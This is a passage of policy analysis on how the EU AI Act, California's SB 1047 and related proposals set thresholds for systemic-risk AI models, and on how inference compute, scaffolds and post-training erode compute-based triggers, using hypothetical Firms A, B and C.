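The tier lasted six weeks. At the trilogue on October 24 the negotiators discussed foundation models without reaching agreement, as a later Council of the EU note records. Talks then stalled on November 10 because, as Bareis (2023) recounts, France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and preferred to regulate the application of AI, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). On November 28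 Spain sent out another Council of the EU note with a new draft, in which the tier was gone. Parts of its threshold survived in the rules for models:

| Possible trigger | October 17 | November 28 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The level expected of the best models of 2024–25 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Places a system in the at-scale tier | Places a model in the systemic-risk category | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
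| 45 million end users | Places a system in the at-scale tier | Dropped | The number of end users is a factor, with no set figure |

The November note gives no reason for dropping the tier. The best evidence of what opponents disliked is Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper in which the company asked negotiators to reject the tier. Google argued that the number of users changes over time, becomes known only after release, and is hard to establish when other firms build the model into their own products. It also argued that a few users in critical sectors could do more harm than millions of people using a model for trivial tasks.

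Google was right about critical sectors, as B's 400 banks illustrate, but that is a reason to consider other factors as well as user numbers. Google also accepted that wider use might make harm from known risks more likely. Users are harder to count for models than for finished systems, whose providers often have a list of accounts. Spain thought the calculation was straightforward for systems that customers reach through the provider's own servers.

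Google's point about overlap was stronger. The same firm often provides both a very capable model and the popular chatbot built on it, so it would have had to manage similar risks under two sets of rules. Spain had already acknowledged in its October note that somebody would have to work out which risks to handle at which level.

Lobbying may have contributed to the result. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that large technology companies had privileged access to senior policymakers in the final months. But Google also objected to the compute threshold, which survived. A likelier explanation is that Spain needed a smaller package to win over the three governments, and the at-scale tier was the easiest part to remove. The DSA also offered a partial substitute for that tier. Under explanatory text in the November draft, a model built into a very large platform would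 normally be presumed to meet the AI Act's duties, because the platform already had to manage systemic risks under the DSA.

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

### How a model enters the category

The adopted Act has a separate definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide it into three elements:

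- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model into the products that other firms build on it.

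Under Article 51 (European Commission edition), a model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard tests. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to these. The Commission must update the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, using delegated acts, which are rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

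When the Commission considers designating a model, it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
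- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

It is unclear whether reach alone could justify designation. The words "or an impact" suggest that it could, and the European Commission says a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it significantly affects the market for other reasons. Hacker and colleagues think high-impact capabilities are always necessary, because the definition requires the risk to be specific to those capabilities. On their reading, the Commission could not designate a mediocre model just because half of Europe's hospitals relied on it. The ambiguity probably goes back to November 2023, when Spain moved the business-user test from systems to models but kept a definition of systemic risk based on capabilities.

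The procedure in Article 52 puts most of the initial work on the provider. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from when it learns that the model will meet the condition, so the period can start before the model exists. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* pointed out in December 2023 that developers would therefore judge for themselves whether the strictest rules applied to them. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out.

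A provider that wants an exemption must show that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the drafters borrowed this step from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform must go to court to contest its designation.

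What the provider must prove is also debatable. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado, 2026) describes the test as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But Article 52 allows the argument even when a model "meets that requirement", so a provider could arguably admit that its model is highly capable and rely on exceptionally good safeguards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The later right to request a reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated by decision, according to the Commission's edition of the article.

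In the MetLife case, the US regulator had to justify treating one company as dangerous. Under the AI Act, the Commission can rely on a numerical threshold, and the provider of any model above it must explain why that model is an exception. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must make the case itself, much as the US regulator did.

Once a model is in the category, Article 55 adds four duties to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

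### Why the drafters chose the model

Supporters of rules for models pointed out that one model can sit inside thousands of products. If the model readily gives instructions for attacking a power grid, its developer can fix the fault once for all of them, whereas separate rules for each product would require thousands of integrators to find and fix the same problem, which many could not do. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that some flaws are built in during development and that small firms using a model might be unable to fix them. Spain's October note likewise treated information from the model's developer as necessary for integrators to build safe products.

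This argument is weaker for a model that customers have downloaded, because the developer cannot correct their copies. It also barely applies to risks that an integrator adds, such as those from B's payment tool.

A test based on the model can also cover a small firm that a revenue threshold would miss, such as a start-up with rich investors, few customers and one of the world's best models. This was at issue in 2023, when Mistral AI, a French developer founded that April, complained loudly about the burden of the proposed rules (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

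Supporters of compute thresholds often say that the thresholds spare small developers, which sounds like the opposite claim. Toner and Fist note that the largest training runs of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would automatically exempt most small firms. Both claims are true because the threshold depends on what a firm spends on training, not on what it earns.

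France, Germany and Italy objected that rules for models abandoned the Act's original principle of regulating each use according to its risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* replies that some risks are not tied to one use, so a law that covers them can still be based on risk. This is persuasive for a model that can help with cyberattacks, since no provider would list that as its intended purpose, but less so for risks such as biased hiring, which the original approach already covered.

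### The compute line as a first filter

*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, criticized thresholds based on training compute, claiming that the number of operations had no bearing on a model's risk. The signatories preferred to make extra duties depend on openness, so that a developer that published its model and documented its risks would face none. That would reward transparency, but it would also exempt dangerous models that anyone could download.

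Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable if their design, training method and data stayed the same, but pointed out that these kept changing. It added that two models trained with equal compute would fall on the same side of a compute threshold even if one was less safe because it had not been carefully tested. Google proposed judging models by their performance, much as cars are judged by crash tests.

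The example of the two models is correct, but the purpose of the compute threshold is to decide whose models need examination, and a careful developer can show its work during that examination. Google conceded in the same paper that suitable crash tests for AI were not yet established, so in 2023 they could not replace the threshold, crude as it was. Toner and Fist thought compute was fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type. They did not think it would be enough by itself in the long run. The drafters evidently agreed, since they let providers contest the presumption and let the Commission designate models below the threshold.

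The number of models known to exceed the filter's threshold has grown since the deal. Hacker (2023), writing the day after the deal, knew only of GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others above 10^25 FLOP, and thought the threshold too high. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 such models from 12 developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

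Several US states use a higher threshold than the EU, 10^26 FLOP, and the number of models above it is growing similarly. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, many of them well behind the best. Regulators could raise it regularly or define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover only about 14 to 16 a year through 2028. This would keep the category small, but older models would fall outside it while people were still using them.

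### Two questions in one definition

Hacker and colleagues object to that consequence, arguing that the Act merges the question of what a systemic risk is with the question of which providers should carry extra duties. Because the definition requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it implies that no other model can pose one. Yet older and smaller image generators can produce fake sexual images of real people on a huge scale. Hacker and colleagues also contrast the Act's definition, which starts from the capabilities of individual models, with financial regulation, which addresses how institutions affect one another.

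Much depends on the word "specific". If it means that a type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, since weaker models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it means only that the most advanced models must have the relevant ability, even ordinary text generation might count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading but conclude that the law supports an intermediate one, under which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. For example, the risk of someone making a biological weapon would qualify if the best models gave an attacker much more help than older models did.

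This reading can leave out false statements by chatbots. Hacker and colleagues cite tests by Chelli and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 made up 40% of the references it gave for medical reviews and GPT-4 made up 29%. If newer models make fewer such errors, the risk is hardly specific to them, even though far more people may rely on what they write. The risk could still be covered on the grounds that people are more likely to believe a polished falsehood, though Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis.

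The definition therefore affects what the duties cover as well as when they apply. Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", and a provider could argue that a harm doesn't count if older models cause it just as often. Even a provider clearly subject to Article 55 might then have no duty under it to look for a widespread harm.

Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model that is no longer among the most advanced can lose its classification even though its risks and uses have not changed. The fixed compute threshold delays this. A model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP will still be above 10^25 FLOP in ten years, so it leaves the category only if the Commission raises the threshold or accepts the provider's arguments. But the Act requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in step with the state of the art, and the problem will grow if it does.

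There is a case for lifting some duties for older models. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a set level of risk, and they favor focusing on the first group because nobody yet knows what those models can do. After two years of public use, researchers know much more about a model, and potential targets of its misuse may have better defenses. This justifies lifting a duty to search for unknown abilities, but not a duty to deal with a known harm that continues.

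The paper proposes defining systemic risk by its effects and listing separately the conditions under which a provider must carry Article 55 duties. Those conditions could include training compute, test results, release date or the provider's size. Legislators could openly defend them as ways to spare small firms or save regulators' time, without implying that every other model is harmless. The paper would also drop the requirement of an impact on the EU market, since discrimination or damage to democratic debate can be serious without much effect on trade. Separating the two questions seems right, and it need not add any providers to the category. However, it would give those already in it more risks to assess, and some of those risks would be harder to test for than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

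### Firms A and C under the Act

Firm A trained its model with 2×10^26 FLOP, 20 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. At a steady pace, the run would have crossed the threshold when it was 5% complete, but A's two weeks to notify the Commission would have started earlier, once it knew how much compute the run would use. A's revenue of $2 billion is irrelevant to the threshold. A could argue for an exception by explaining why a model trained with that much compute poses no systemic risk.

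A would then owe all four Article 55 duties. These clearly include testing whether the model can find security holes in banking software. The run on a healthy bank is a harder case, because it results from 400 agents reacting to one another in the same way, and much less capable software could react that way too. A could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and that A therefore has no duty to assess it.

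Firm C trained its model with 9×10^24 FLOP, 90% of the Act's threshold, so the Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. C must still notify the Commission if the model does have them, but whether it does may depend on how much computation the testers let it use. Article 51 calls for "appropriate" tools but does not specify how much computation to allow, so C could honestly conclude that it has nothing to notify.

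The Commission could designate the model anyway, and under Annex XIII it could consider test results, access to tools and the number of users. It would first have to notice the model and gather evidence, most likely after release. C might also trigger the presumption without a designation by training the same model further. The Act counts cumulative training compute, so just over 10^24 additional FLOP, about 11% of what C had already used, would be enough.

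## Evidence that capability depends on more than the model, 2023 to 2026

Firm C could stay outside the EU's category because a threshold on training compute is based on the assumption that training fixes what a model can do. If that were true, a regulator could judge a model once, from facts about its training, and the judgment would hold wherever the model was used.

The assumption fitted the models that the AI Act's drafters knew. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute at the time. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and more compute at that stage reliably made models more capable. Even in 2023, though, researchers showed that additions requiring little compute sometimes improved a finished model as much as a far larger training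 run would have.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Examples are teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and writing a program that lets it work as an agent. The techniques helped on different tests, and a gain of five percentage points may be trivial on one test and impressive on another. To compare them, the reviewers asked how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

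1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score on a test.
2. Add the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer taught a model trained with about 1.5×10^22 FLOP to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. This tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training compute. With the tools, the model beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. The model did not improve on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

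Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and the tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took the figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single one. GPT-3 also differed from Toolformer's base model in more than size, so the tools may not explain the whole factor of 20. The measure does not work for tasks that the bare model cannot do at all, such as playing a computer game, because no amount of extra training would give a text model the controls.

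The review is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their ordinary products. Its point about who can make such improvements is still relevant. Few organizations could afford the estimated $50 million in computation needed to train GPT-4, but thousands could afford to improve it afterwards. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which a developer applies protective measures before its model reaches a capability level considered dangerous.

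### Reasoning models

The problem became clearer in late 2024 with o1, which OpenAI had trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's 2025 article compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on competition mathematics, up from 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

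Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such results into compute-equivalent gains. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and estimated from it that an ordinary model would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on the science questions. Across several tests and two companies' models, Epoch's central estimate was about 10 times, but anything from 1 to 100 times was plausible, partly because Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model was based on. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

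Epoch attributed roughly half of the gain to the additional training and half to the longer reasoning. A threshold on training compute counts the additional training but gives it too little weight. It leaves out the longer reasoning, because that computation happens during inference, which is each time somebody uses the model. Using more computation during inference to improve answers is called inference scaling.

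Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how one kind of computation can stand in for the other. Ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Taking a middle value and counting in factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × additional inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP if it ran with 10,000 times as much inference compute (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord says this "threatens to break" the whole approach of basing thresholds on training compute.

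The example assumes that additional computation keeps helping. Ord points out that many methods reach a plateau, where more computation stops helping, and that raising the plateau takes skilled research. But by the end of 2024 OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

### Why legislators can't simply count inference too

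*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave out inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of performance. That is sensible for a researcher comparing two systems, but inference would make an awkward legal trigger because the amount depends on each user and task, whereas the amount of training compute is a fact about the model. One copy of a model could move above and below a threshold based on inference from day to day.

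*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes further practical difficulties. Several parties can each run part of a computation, and an agent can store intermediate results for another agent to use later, so it may be unclear where one run ends and the next begins. The returns to inference also vary with the task and the model, and researchers understand them less well than the returns to training.

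Ord tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference. This would keep the trigger attached to the model, although someone would have to decide which models had received such training. Most new models probably have by now, so the lower threshold could replace the higher one.

Another option is to supervise inference through the companies that run models. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that major providers already had the basic technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the model itself.

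### How the test budget changes the result

Even if a law cannot easily count inference compute, a regulator can at least test a model with plenty of it. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much difference this makes. It ran recent models on the same tasks with different limits on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

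AISI reports the results as time horizons. A model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

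Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a regulator that always tests with the same small budget will underestimate new models by a growing margin. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, reaches the same conclusion.

Larger computation budgets bring diminishing returns, however. In March 2026 AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much computation as the last. More computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

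*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines an expected success rate as a function of seven variables, A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B). M is the model, π is the method for using computation, D is the tasks, I is the information available, E is the environment, H is the surrounding software and B is the budget. Of these variables, a training-compute threshold concerns only the model.

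### The taxonomy of non-model gains

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) brings these effects together in one framework. Goemans, Altman and their colleagues work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Google DeepMind trains some of the most capable models, so it has an interest in how much responsibility stays with model developers, but the paper does not propose reducing it.

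Rules for models work well if the developer can find and reduce dangerous capabilities before release, but less well if other people can later obtain capabilities that the developer never saw. Goemans and colleagues study elicitation, meaning a tester's efforts to get a model to show everything it can do. They divide non-model gains, which are improvements that do not come from a better base model, into three main types.

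**Inference gain** comes from more computation at the time of use. In the best example from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The model wrote 16 solutions to a problem, then produced 16 new ones, each based on four of the old ones picked at random. It continued combining and rewriting solutions in this way for ten steps, without any information about which ones were correct.

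| Test | Single answer | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 41.9% | 47.4% |

The gains were much larger in mathematics than in recalling knowledge, unsurprisingly, because thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing fact. On AIME-25, which has only 30 problems, choosing the most common answer from an equal number of attempts already gave 68.3%. The comparison with o3-mini was also uneven, because the small model had about 160 attempts to write a solution and the larger one did not use the method. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the method also helped stronger models, for example raising Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The study therefore shows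 that a small model can catch up with a larger one used at its ordinary setting, but not with a larger one that gets the same help.

**Systems gain** comes from tools, elaborate prompts, tuning for a narrow purpose and scaffolds (also called harnesses), which are software that lets a model act in several steps, use tools and keep track of its work. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Outside groups have since built comparable systems. Goemans and colleagues also mention a state-sponsored hacking group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool in 2025. Once people know such a design, it can spread freely even if the underlying model stays on its developer's servers.

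**Asset gain** comes from something the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, unusual equipment or a government's expertise. The evidence for it is the weakest of the three. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 review for the claim that specialized data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The review does contain gains that large, but one came from cleaned scientific text combined with a majority vote and another from human examples of following instructions, and neither depended on restricted material. Outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a secret database.

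According to the paper, three other limits of model-level rules may become more important. Embodiment means putting a model in a robot, where a wrong answer can cause a physical accident. Continual learning would let a model's parameters change during use, so a model that had passed its tests could drift into unsafe behavior. Diffusion, the problem in the invented case of the 400 banks, is the combined effect of very wide use, including failures that cascade from one agent to another.

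Goemans and colleagues match each source of capability gain to possible responses. These include better testing and monitoring by developers, duties on the providers of powerful systems, rules for how a whole firm manages risk, controls on what agents may do and how they interact, and monitoring by cloud companies.

| Source of gain | Responses that the paper considers promising |
|---|---|
| Inference | Forecasts of the gain; firm-wide rules; cloud monitoring |
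| Systems | Duties on system providers; firm-wide rules; controls on agents |
| Assets | Tests with national security bodies; monitoring after release |
| Embodiment | Duties shared along the supply chain; work with hardware makers |
| Continual learning | Monitoring after release |
| Diffusion | Firm-wide rules; controls on agents; preparing society for failures |

Most of the responses are still proposals. The paper acknowledges that cloud monitoring raises serious privacy problems, and that the few important system providers would be hard to distinguish from the many whose products add little to the model's capabilities.

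### How much the surrounding software adds

The case for giving duties to system providers depends on how much current models gain from the systems built around them, and recent studies disagree about this. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each on general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and working through several steps. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools.

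On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points if attempts that failed because of a software fault are excluded, or 14 points if they are counted as wrong answers. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most on these tasks, although Starace had publicly predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, the difference was only 6 points, so the effect may depend more on who made the model than on how capable it is. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, which could explain part of the gap.

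*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold designed for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one, and a version of GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. On another programming benchmark, six leading models using the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other. Comparing these gaps somewhat exaggerates the importance of scaffolds relative to models, because a group limited to leading models will have similar scores, and a scaffold that halves a model's score mostly shows how much a poor choice can hurt.

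Differences between good scaffolds are often small. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, found no statistically significant advantage for either of these commercial coding products over METR's default scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, though one scaffold could use 40 times as many tokens as another per solved task.

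*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, suggests that differences in programming scores between scaffolds are shrinking. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calls the question of whether the differences are shrinking contested. It cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues, in which scaffolds helped stronger models less with fixing reported bugs but more with open-ended work on a whole program.

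These results can be reconciled by considering the type of task. For common tasks such as fixing software, many people have worked on scaffolds, and most good ones now perform about equally well. A developer that tests its model with one of them will learn most of what customers could get the model to do. For open-ended or unusual tasks, more of the model's capability remains undiscovered, and a customer may find it before the developer does.

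### Safety and context

Studies of scaffolds and inference are about what a model can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that even someone who knew everything about a model's capabilities could not tell whether it was safe, because safety depends on where and how people use it.

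Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The email may be a routine office message or part of a fraud, depending on the attachment, which the model has no access to. To rule out such misuse, the developer would have to stop the model from writing emails. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, such as in filters that scan incoming email. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor its use and report misuse, because a long record of requests reveals more about a user's purpose than any single request.

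Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers have the right incentives to look for misuse. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can correct the answer and avoid bad publicity. But if it finds that criminals could build a powerful tool out of harmless answers, it may have no remedy and would have to admit that it released the model anyway. They would therefore leave such testing to outsiders and use the results to prepare defenses.

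The essay makes exceptions for material that is harmful whatever its purpose, such as sexual images of children. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. Cullen's (2024) direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to ruling out any one place to intervene. In Cullen's view, some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and choosing between them takes judgment.

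Cullen's position is the better guide for legislation, and the growth of agents has strengthened it. A request for one email gives a model little information about the email's purpose, but an agent that looks up the victims, writes to them and collects the money has information about almost the whole crime. Its developer can therefore reasonably train it to refuse. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts, but it is now harder to argue that models in general lack the context to recognize misuse.

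### The base model as the point of control

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of inference can achieve. Big Sleep and many other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. If large gains require excellent models, a regulator could concentrate on the few firms that train them.

Much of the evidence suggests that the base model still matters. In the survey's programming figures, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a larger difference than that between the best and worst scaffolds for the older model. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of additional computation also suggests that a better base model multiplies the other gains. It would be unwise to assume that pre-training has stopped producing better base models, and the argument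 for looking beyond the model doesn't depend on that assumption.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the minimum capability available to everyone is rising. The most dangerous capabilities may continue to appear first in the best models, but more people can reach any given level as smaller models improve and methods for using them spread. A regulator that monitored only frontier models would miss capabilities in other models that had been at the frontier two years earlier.

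Ord gives a reason to worry less about this. If a small model needs vast amounts of inference to do something dangerous, its users have to pay for that inference each time, which makes a downloadable or stolen model less useful than an equally capable one whose developer has already paid for the training. Goemans and colleagues see more danger in downloadable models, because inference narrows the gap between them and the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Which effect is greater probably depends on how often a harmful task has to succeed. High running costs would discourage a fraudster who needs a million cheap messages, but not someone who needs one correct answer and can wait for it.

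The objection is right that control is strongest at the model, at least while the developer runs it on its own servers. But the same evidence counts against relying on a test at release, because if better models gain more from later additions, an early test will miss the most in the most capable models. This supports using the model to decide which developers need attention, and requiring those developers to test with large budgets and good scaffolds and to repeat the tests after release.

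### What this means for Firms B and C

By Ord's rule of thumb, Firm C's model, trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, would need about 16% more inference compute to perform like a model trained exactly at the EU's compute threshold. To match Firm A's model, which took 22 times as much training compute, it would need about 84 times as much inference compute. The rule is imprecise, so the real figure could be anywhere from 22 to nearly 500 times, and C's model might stop improving before it caught up. It also would not overtake A's model if A's customers used just as much inference compute.

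C's duty to notify could depend on the test budget, because its model might look far weaker than the best models with 2.5 million tokens per task but close to them with 50 million. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by asking for results at several budgets, including the largest a determined customer could afford. Ord's lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover C without any test, because C trained its model to reason at length.

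Firm B used 15% as much compute to tune the model as A had used to train it. That is far more than usual, but it is a poor guide to how much B improved the model, since the 2023 review found large gains from less than 1% of training compute. B could measure the improvement by giving the same tasks to its own agent and to A's model in a standard scaffold. If the two perform about equally well, A's tests probably cover most of what B's agent can do. If B's agent does much better, Goemans and colleagues would have B run its own evaluations and add its own safeguards, much as the developers of the best models do now.

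Such a comparison still wouldn't reveal the risk from B's payment tool, which would exist even if the agent were no more capable than A's model. A rule that applied only to integrators who made a model more capable would let B ignore this risk.

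## The United States turns from the model to the developer, 2024 to 2026

American legislators first chose the same kind of trigger as the EU. In August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a late amendment added the cost test to keep the bill from covering more and more models as compute got cheaper.

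The developer of such a model would have had to submit a safety plan showing how it would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages after a breach. Anyone who tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

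Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. OpenAI's release of o1-mini earlier that month illustrated the first objection. This small reasoning model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Most supporters had defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and o1-mini belonged to that generation despite being small.

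### The case for regulating the developer

Newsom's second complaint suggested regulating how AI is used, and Texas legislators were seriously considering such rules until March 2025. Their bill, HB 1709, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected a consumer's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill would have burdened far more people than a rule for models. On their reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to complete an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. They add that a model's users can do little about a tendency to deceive that it acquired in training.

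They therefore propose regulating the firm, arguing in part that training compute is becoming harder to define. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a better design for neural networks, and its developer uses the design to train a successor with too little compute to qualify. Should the successor count because of where its design came from, and would the answer change if human researchers had contributed half of the idea? Training compute is also hard to define for a model that keeps learning after release. Counting all the computation from running it would push almost any popular model over the threshold, while counting none would leave out some real training.

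Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they worry that each state will answer them differently, so that a model is covered by the law in one state but not in another. They also worry that developers will adjust their training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch them, which would be expensive and improve safety little.

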